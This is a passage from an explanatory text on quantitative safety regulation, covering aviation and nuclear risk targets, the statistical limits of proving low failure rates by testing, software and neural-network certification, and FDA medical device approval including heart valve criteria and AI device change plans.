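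In a worked example in the circular, seven combinations of failures would each be catastrophic. Their probabilities add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the overall limit, but the design still does not meet the new limits. One back-up, checked every 1,000 hours, has a 4 in 1,000 chance of a hidden failure, which is too high. Checking it every 250 hours would bring that chance within the limit. A main part also fails twice in 100,000 hours, which is too often when its back-up may already have failed.

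The rule also requires the inspections that these calculations depend on. Airlines had previously carried out these inspections as industry practice. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in January 2020. The American version took effect in September 2024.

### Adding up the ways to damage a reactor

Severe reactor accidents have been too rare for engineers to start from an accident rate and divide it up. They instead build a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the failures leading to an accident. Its main tools are event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of power from the grid, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Engineers get the probability at each branch from fault trees.

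The example below follows one path through an event tree, with invented numbers. A reactor's fuel still produces heat after shutdown, so many plants need electricity to circulate cooling water.

| Step | Chance of this step | Frequency of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | – | 1 in 20 years |
| All emergency generators fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 years |
| Batteries run out before power returns, and the fuel overheats | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 years |
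| The containment building fails early and releases radioactive material | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 million years |

Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that reach the third kind of outcome gives the core damage frequency. The large early release frequency covers the worst of these accidents, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can shelter or leave. The usual benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

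These benchmarks stand in for the health objectives in the 1986 safety goals. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses core damage frequency to represent the risk of a later death from cancer and large early release frequency to represent the risk of a prompt death. A company may calculate the health risks directly, but it then has to make more assumptions to model what happens to people after the release. By a rough calculation, a plant at the large early release benchmark of 1 in 100,000 would meet the cap on prompt deaths (5 in 10 million) as long as such a release killed no more than 1 in 20 people living within a mile.

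Common causes of failure matter as much here as in aircraft. Suppose the plant has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that affects both, such as bad fuel, both would fail about 1 time in 1,000, the figure in the table. At Fukushima, the same earthquake cut off outside power and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the emergency generators.

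A full assessment therefore has to cover earthquakes, fires, floods and high winds as well as faults that begin inside the plant, and include periods when the reactor is shut down. Many assessments cover less, but the NRC may accept a partial one if the company shows that the omitted risks would not change the decision.

### Judging changes to a plant

Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses these frequencies to judge changes to an existing American plant that need the NRC's approval. A company might want to test a valve less often, or to keep running for longer while it repairs a generator. It calculates both frequencies before and after the change and compares the increases with these bands:

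| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, even without a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below the benchmark |
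| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider the change |

Suppose the company running the plant in the event tree wants to allow longer generator repairs, and this raises the chance of having no generator from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The frequency of core damage on that path rises from 5 in a million to 7.5 in a million a year, and the increase of 2.5 in a million falls in the middle band. One in 20 of these accidents leads to a large early release, so the frequency of large early releases rises by 1.25 in 10 million a year, also in the middle band. The NRC would consider the request if the company could show that the plant's total frequencies were below 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release.

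A company could try to avoid the limits by splitting a big change into small ones. Ten changes that each added slightly less than 1 in a million would together add almost 1 in 100,000. The NRC therefore expects companies to track the cumulative effect. When a company combines changes in one request, it also may not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst steam generator tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The guide gives no reason for this, but risk estimates are usually less certain for rare events.

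The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries between the bands imprecise to give itself some discretion, and its staff examine a request more closely as it approaches a boundary. But a company with permission to approve its own changes must treat the figures as firm limits and bring any change that exceeds them to the NRC.

To be approved, a change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the company is asking for an exemption, and it must preserve safety margins and defence in depth, however small its calculated effect on risk. Afterwards, the company must monitor the plant to check whether the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

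### Why fixed design rules remain

Defence in depth means using successive layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. The NRC counts four layers at a reactor: a robust design that makes accidents unlikely, systems that prevent core damage if an accident starts, a containment that holds radioactive material if the core is damaged, and arrangements for protecting people from any material that escapes.

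A plant could meet the probability targets without having all of these layers. For example, a plant with a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in a million a year would meet the benchmark for large early releases, which is 1 in 100,000, even without a containment. The containment might look like a waste of money if the calculation were right, but if it had missed an important cause of accidents, only the containment would protect the neighbours from a melting core. The NRC therefore asks for a reasonable balance among the layers, and expects the containment of newer plants to stay leaktight for roughly 24 hours after core damage in the more likely severe accidents.

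Similarly, a company may sometimes compensate for weaker equipment with more inspections or a manual action, but it must show that it does not rely too heavily on these procedures.

The NRC considered a more permissive approach that would have let companies remove any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and whose benefits did not justify its cost. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. Similarly, a calculated failure probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA's rule if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

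Fixed rules can require a company to spend money on equipment that contributes very little to safety while a more serious weakness gets less attention. This is the main argument for giving calculated risk more weight, and American policy is moving that way. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC's proposed rule is 553 pages long. According to the NRC's advisory committee, one of the rule's main topics is a set of alternative acceptance criteria based on risk and performance. The NRC also wants to define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in its regulations. A design basis event is conventionally an accident that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, so the line between the two categories determines how much equipment gets built. In August 2026 the agency published a draft guide on broader measures of risk and matching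 objectives, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

### Calculated and observed core damage

The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. A wider definition would also count partial melting at some early plants, including Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

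How surprising this record is depends on the accident frequency one initially expected. The table counts Fukushima as one accident and assumes that accidents happen independently and at the same rate at every reactor.

| True frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | About 1 in 760,000 |

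The record is therefore compatible with the usual benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but not with an average of 1 in 100,000 over the whole history of nuclear power, let alone 1 in a million. Yet Japanese utilities now estimate that their plants fall between those last two figures. Critics conclude that the calculations are systematically too optimistic. They have a plausible explanation, since every accident that the engineers overlook makes the total too low, whereas ordinary errors in failure rates might cancel out.

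Modellers reply that the comparison mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl's was a Soviet design that became unstable at low power and had no full containment, and its operators had switched off safety systems. Much of the record also predates the improvements that owners made to their plants in response to these accidents. Many older assessments covered only faults that began inside the plant, so they did not consider tsunamis.

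These are good reasons not to apply the historical average to a modern plant, but they don't make the lowest figures credible. Leaving out Chernobyl still leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more would be under 2% if the true frequency were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The point about scope also supports much of the criticism, because a figure that leaves out tsunamis is not the plant's full core damage frequency. Comparisons between two versions of the same plant are more trustworthy, because leaving a hazard out of both totals usually doesn't change the difference between them, unless the modification affects the plant's defences against that hazard.

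It will take a long time to learn from experience whether the improvements have worked. Reactors have run for about 5,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without another core-damage accident. If the true frequency were still as high as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having no such accident over that period would be about 58%.

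## Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The accident-free years since Fukushima are too few to show that modern reactors meet even the usual benchmark for core damage. A manufacturer testing a new system has the same problem. A test with no failures is evidence against a high failure rate, but the lower the rate the manufacturer wants to show, the longer the test must run.

### Deriving the bound

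Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It survives one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is small, a system with failure rate *p* would probably have failed during the test, so a clean test suggests that the true rate is lower. Engineers commonly accept the claim when the probability is at most 5%:

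(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is very close to −*p*, so the test needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

This claim has 95% confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or higher would fail such a test at least 19 times in 20. Reaching 99% confidence requires 4.6/*p* trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/*p* trials in total.

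An emergency shutdown system might have to work on all but 1 in 1,000 demands, which are the occasions when it has to act. To show this by testing, engineers would need 3,000 successful demands, which they could complete in three weeks at ten minutes each.

Testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years, to show that an aircraft meets the aviation limit for catastrophic failure of one in a billion per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still take about 340 years.

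Self-driving cars fall between these cases. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to do this. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

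A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but driving that many cars is no longer a test before release, and the 96 deaths would happen on public roads.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, but their calculation only applies if nobody died in a crash and the software and driving conditions stayed much the same throughout. Service data are far more informative about common events, such as injury crashes. Waymo reports 841 fewer of these than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%,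 which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030 (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). In an independent study of about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

### The case against certifying software by testing

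Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. A program with a design fault may give the wrong answer every time it receives a particular input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that this uncertainty makes the failures random. They assume that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, and argue that engineers would need even more testing if that chance changed over time.

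If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Testing would still take too long if developers fixed each bug as it appeared and projected the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because each remaining bug is harder to find than the last.

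*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports diminishing returns from testing a real command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer can't simply assume that the system is at least as reliable as it was before the repair.

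Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests can't run much faster than real use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheaper computers now make far more simulated testing possible. The result then depends more on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

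Their 1993 argument also accounts for what engineers believe before the test. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To have the same confidence in a further billion hours, the observer needs either a billion hours without a failure or strong evidence from outside the test.

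### Can other evidence fill the gap?

One source of such evidence is the developer's record. If all *n* systems built with a method have met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no prior knowledge of the method's success rate. After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Combining this record with a failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

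A long service history supports a calculated failure rate for reused software only if the new use supplies inputs with the same distribution as the old one and if somebody would have noticed every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of a program with a hidden maintenance mode. The old users never entered the combination of inputs that switches it on, but the new application occasionally does, and the program then stops doing its job. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

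Another approach is to use redundancy, as hardware designers do. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on 1 input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours.

In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Butler and Finelli report that later experiments confirmed this. Programmers make similar mistakes, but that isn't the only reason. Some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of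 the easy ones:

- failure rate of each version: 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000
- both fail, if independent: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million
- both actually fail: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

Diversity still reduces failures tenfold here, but multiplying the two failure rates overstates the benefit by a factor of a hundred. Engineers can't easily measure how often two versions fail together. If that happened once in 10 million hours, they would probably see no joint failure in a century of testing and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

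A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those no test would reach. But the proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description omits something about the real aircraft, the proof will not reveal the omission.

Despite these arguments, testing can still support numerical reliability claims for some software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit. A small shutdown program that acts rarely is much easier to test than an air traffic control system. Designers can also avoid relying on software to have an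 extremely low failure rate. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get some of it from elsewhere.

### Levels of rigour in place of a measured rate

Developers can show aviation authorities that airborne software is fit for certification by following a document called DO-178C. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition that an error in it could cause. Higher levels require more checks, and someone other than the developer must do more of them. The tests must also exercise more of the code.

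| Level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition within a decision, showing that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | The main requirements, with no minimum coverage of the code |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing under DO-178C |

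Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are turning and the landing gear carries weight. At level C, the tests must run the instruction that allows reverse thrust. At level B, they must also include a case where the program blocks it. At level A, they must show that changing either condition alone can change the result. Developers also have to trace the code to written requirements, which helps reviewers find code that no requirement calls for.

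The level does not come with a failure rate. An earlier edition, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, explained that no existing method could estimate the probability of remaining software errors reliably enough to set a numerical requirement. The one-in-a-billion calculation for an aircraft system therefore covers hardware failures, and the software has to meet a level of rigour instead.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industries such as chemicals, sets numerical limits on the failure rate at each of its safety integrity levels (SILs). The table applies the 3/*p* bound to the highest failure rate allowed at each level, following Ladkin and Littlewood.

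| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Failures per hour in continuous use, below | Clean running time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

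These targets apply to a whole safety function, such as detecting high pressure and opening a valve. The software inherits the function's SIL, but the developer does not have to demonstrate a failure rate for the software. The standard instead recommends development methods, which are more demanding at higher SILs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the software's failure rate to an assessor, but know of very few cases in which one has done so adequately.

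### Whether good process is enough

Littlewood and Strigini object that authorities demand a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accept weaker evidence. In 2011 they found that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what failure rate a given level of process demonstrates. They regard careful reviews and proofs as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If a fault remains, these checks do not show how often it will cause a failure.

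The best defence of DO-178C is its service record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. This could be strong evidence. If airliners had flown a billion hours with such software without a crash of this kind, the 3/*p* bound would put the average rate of such crashes, for all the software on board, below 3 per billion hours.

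However, the record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The software did what its designers had specified, so the fault lay in the specification and in the design of the system. Pilots and back-up systems may have prevented other software errors from becoming crashes. An average over past programs is a good guide only to a new program that resembles them.

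Critics can point to a poor record elsewhere. Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk for specialists in dependable computing, that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough for authorisation are often wrong. On balance, the aviation record is good evidence that requirements, reviews, tests and back-ups together work for conventional flight software, but it does not show that the process would work equally well for software built differently.

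### Neural networks in aircraft

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, so reviewers can't trace each number to a written requirement. Running every line of its code in tests also reveals little, because the same few lines run whatever the network has learned.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have both issued initial guidance on certifying machine-learning systems. EASA's concept paper adds checks of the training data, the training process and the trained model to the usual development process. EASA expects evidence that the model behaves stably across all its intended operating conditions, and does not accept statistical testing alone. A proposed new issue, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, was still under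 consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote. Researchers have shown that some machine-learning systems, such as one that reads runway signs, can satisfy conventional methods up to level C, but levels A and B need new methods.

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small network, but the computation quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Levy and Perl propose a statistical alternative in which an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and testers estimate the network's actual failure probability from slightly altered inputs. To avoid needing 3/*p* samples, Levy and Perl fit a normal curve to the network's scores and use its tail to estimate the probability of rare failures. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. But the method depends on the curve being accurate in its tail, where there are the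 fewest observations, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal assumption does not hold everywhere.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do not estimate a failure rate. They studied simplified versions of ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The full system chooses its advice from tables too large for current aircraft computers. A neural network can store most of the same information in much less space, but a wrong answer could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft.

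Their solution, called a safety net, starts by running the trained network on every entry in the original table. The engineers store the correct answer in a small correction table wherever the network gives the wrong advice. In flight, the computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. A badly trained network needs a larger correction table, but the combined system still gives the right answer for every entry in the original table.

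For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were right on 99.65% of entries, and the combined system took up less than 5 megabytes. For vertical manoeuvres, they were right on 97.77%, and the system took up about 223 megabytes. The original needs at least 4 gigabytes. Without the correction table, the vertical networks would have given the wrong advice for about 1 entry in 45, a far higher failure rate than aviation allows.

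The guarantee covers only the listed combinations of values such as distance and direction. The computer rounds a real encounter to the nearest listed combination, whereas the original system interpolates between entries. The horizontal version also fixes both aircraft at a single speed. Covering the full operating range would take about 1.2 billion entries per network instead of about 54,000. The safety net would also reproduce any bad advice in the original table.

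The method also needs a complete list of inputs with the right answer for each. Collision avoidance has one because engineers had already calculated the table that the network compresses. A network that finds a runway in a camera image has no such list, since nobody can write down every possible image. Its developer would have to show that it works on new images, and EASA's concept paper acknowledges that the mathematical bounds available for this are typically too loose for large networks.

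## Medical devices: weighing benefit against risk

Medical regulators approve devices that they know will harm some patients, whereas aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects to see one. The usual benchmark for artificial heart valves made of animal tissue is about 2.5 blockages from blood clots per 100 patients each year, but many of these patients would die sooner without the valve. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, therefore considers whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and sets no general limit on how often a device may injure someone. Under this test, a complication rate that is acceptable for a heart valve could be too high for a contact lens.

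### Device classes and the two main routes to market

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. The examples come from Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*.

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minimal | Tongue depressor | No review before sale |
| II | Moderate | Powered wheelchair | 510(k) clearance |
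| III | High | Implantable pacemaker | Premarket approval |

To get premarket approval, a manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective, which normally requires a clinical trial. To get 510(k) clearance, it must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a similar device already legally on sale. Laboratory tests are often sufficient to show this. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route.

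Between 2008 and 2017 the FDA cleared 28,246 devices through the 510(k) route and gave premarket approval to 310. For premarket approval, the FDA judges a device on its own evidence, whereas a 510(k) device has to be about as good as its predicate, so the standard it must meet depends on how good the predicate was.

### Residual risk under ISO 14971

On either route, manufacturers commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. Suppose a company makes a pump that delivers a painkiller into a vein. Its engineers list the ways the pump could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimate the risk of each. If the pump gives an overdose once in 10,000 treatments, and 1 overdose in 50 causes serious injury, the risk of serious injury from an overdose is 1 in 500,000 per treatment.

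The company compares this figure with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard requires the company to set these criteria but does not supply numbers. If the risk is too high, the engineers first look for a safer design, such as a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. They then consider protective measures, such as an automatic shut-off. Warnings and training come last, because they work only if a busy nurse remembers them. The engineers must also check whether a remedy creates a new hazard, such as a shut-off that triggers by mistake and leaves a patient in pain.

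The risk that remains is called the residual risk. If it still exceeds the criteria and the company can't practicably reduce it further, the company may go ahead only if it can show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. The company then weighs all the pump's residual risks together. After launch, it must collect reports from users and revisit its estimates.

The manufacturer has a lot of discretion, since it writes the criteria and makes the first judgement about benefit. But the trade-off is easier to defend for medical devices than for a nuclear plant, because the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit, and can refuse the treatment.

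### A numerical criterion for heart valves

Artificial heart valves are an exception because they have numerical criteria. At a workshop in 1993, the FDA proposed requiring randomised trials, which would assign patients by chance to a new valve or an existing one. Manufacturers wanted to compare each new valve with "objective performance criteria" instead, meaning the complication rates of valves that doctors already accepted. The FDA's 1994 guidance included the manufacturers' method, according to *The Story of OPC*, a talk by a researcher at Oregon Health & Science University (Grunkemeier, 2023).

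The FDA based the criteria on published studies and earlier applications. The studies alone covered more than 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years (one valve-year is one valve implanted for one year). The rate for each complication is the number of cases divided by the valve-years, leaving out the first month after surgery. For example, twelve infections in 1,000 valve-years is a rate of 1.2% a year.

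A new valve passed if its rate was, with 95% confidence, below twice the criterion. The researchers who proposed the factor of two called it "arbitrary".

The requirement for 800 valve-years came from the criterion of 1.2% a year, which applied to infections, among other complications. Over 800 valve-years, a valve that exactly matched the criterion would average 9.6 infections, and a valve twice as bad would average 19.2. Actual counts vary by chance, so the regulator needs a cut-off between the two. If it passed every valve with 12 infections or fewer, and infections occurred independently:

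- a valve at twice the criterion would pass about 6% of the time
- a valve at the criterion would pass about 83% of the time

These are close to the FDA's chosen figures of 5% and 80%. With only 400 valve-years, a cut-off strict enough to reject the bad valve would also reject the average one about half the time.

Even 800 valve-years is too few for rarer complications. The limit for a clot that blocks the valve was 0.4% a year, twice the criterion of 0.2%. By the 3/*p* rule, showing a rate below 0.4% takes 750 valve-years without a case, so a valve with even one case in 800 valve-years would fail. A valve whose true rate was exactly 0.2% would have at least one case, and so fail, about 80% of the time.

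An international committee published revised criteria in 2014. It lowered all the rates and dropped two complications, "all bleeding" and "all leak". It also stopped requiring statistical confidence, so a valve's observed rate only had to be below twice the criterion. A valve whose true rate was exactly at that limit would pass about half the time instead of 1 time in 20, although the lower criteria partly offset this.

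A valve can miss a criterion and still reach the market. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017) for Medtronic's Avalus valve compares its trial results with the older criteria. The valve met the limits for clots, leaks and infection, but the rate of major bleeding was 2.5% a year, above the limit of 1.8%. The FDA approved the valve because all the bleeds were related to blood-thinning drugs and did not point to a fault in the valve. That explanation may well be right, but the trial had no control group that could confirm it.

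A rate per valve-year can also obscure how briefly each valve was followed. The trial's 864 patients contributed 834 patient-years after the first month, or about a year each. No valve wore out in that time, but this is little evidence of how the valves will perform in their tenth year. Medtronic also ran valves through 200 million cycles in the laboratory, but that represents only five years of use.

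Grunkemeier reports that complications after surgery have forced only one approved heart valve off the market. Its manufacturer had avoided the test by getting the valve approved as a modification of an earlier one, and a later analysis found that the newer valve would have failed. This is encouraging, though one case can't show how many bad valves the test has stopped. The method also depends on a long record of similar products. Grunkemeier, Jin and Starr (2006), in *Prosthetic Heart Valves*, argue that it suits surgical valves because their mechanism is simple and their effectiveness is easy to document. *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria* (2016) reports that the FDA traditionally required randomised trials for valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel.

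### When to stop a trial

A trial exposes patients to a device before anyone knows whether it is safe, so it needs its own stop rule. Many trials, including the one for Avalus, have an independent data safety monitoring board, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product. In a randomised trial, the investigators often don't know which patients received which treatment, but the board can see the results for each group and may notice that one group is dying faster. The board examines the data at planned "interim looks" and can recommend stopping the trial if the device is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to settle the question.

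Checking the data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a new device and an old one are equally safe. A statistician who compares them once, using the customary 5% threshold, has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real. A statistician who compares them up to five times, stopping at the first significant result, has a 14% chance. If the five comparisons were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, but it is lower because each comparison includes the data from the previous ones.

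Trial designers deal with this by setting stricter thresholds in advance. The table shows two well-known sets of thresholds for five evenly spaced looks at the data. Both keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, using 5% every time | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
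| 3 | 11% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds make it very hard to stop a trial early. This is useful when early results look good, because small samples often exaggerate a benefit, but it makes the thresholds much less suitable for detecting harm. If 20 patients had died by the first look, 19 of them in the group with the new device, the trial would continue. Designers therefore often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and accept more false alarms.

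Fixing the boundaries in advance also prevents a company from checking the data every week and stopping the trial when the results happen to look good. But the boundaries are usually guidelines for the board, which also considers how serious the injuries are and what other trials have found. The board normally only makes a recommendation, and the trial's sponsor decides.

### AI devices that change after approval

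A trial or laboratory test covers only the version of the device that the manufacturer submitted. Developers of AI software often want to retrain it on new data, but under the ordinary rules a significant change to a cleared device needs a new 510(k) application. Proposals for drug-style approval of frontier AI would also have to address changes made after approval.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's current guidance, recommends that a plan include the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. In a summary of the guidance's first final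 version, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) described such changes as "pre-authorized" by the FDA.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it twice a year on scans from additional hospitals. The company would release the new version only if it found at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test scans, with no loss of accuracy for any age group. Teaching the program to look for tumours would fall outside this plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

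Under the plan, the company operates its own small safety gate, using criteria the FDA has already accepted. The gate is only as good as its tests, and many AI devices reached the market with little clinical testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that recalls were uncommon but came early, mostly among products without clinical validation. It suggests making clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The manufacturer would then bear the burden of missing evidence, much as a boiler's user does under the deadline in Britain's boiler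 rules.

### Does 510(k) clearance let unsafe devices through?

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, is the best-known criticism of 510(k) clearance. It concluded that the process, with some exceptions, is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness and should be replaced. A device may be equivalent to a predicate that was equivalent to an older one, and so on back to products on sale before Congress created the system in 1976. Nobody had systematically assessed those original products. The review committee found too little information to say whether cleared devices were safe, but thought that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them.

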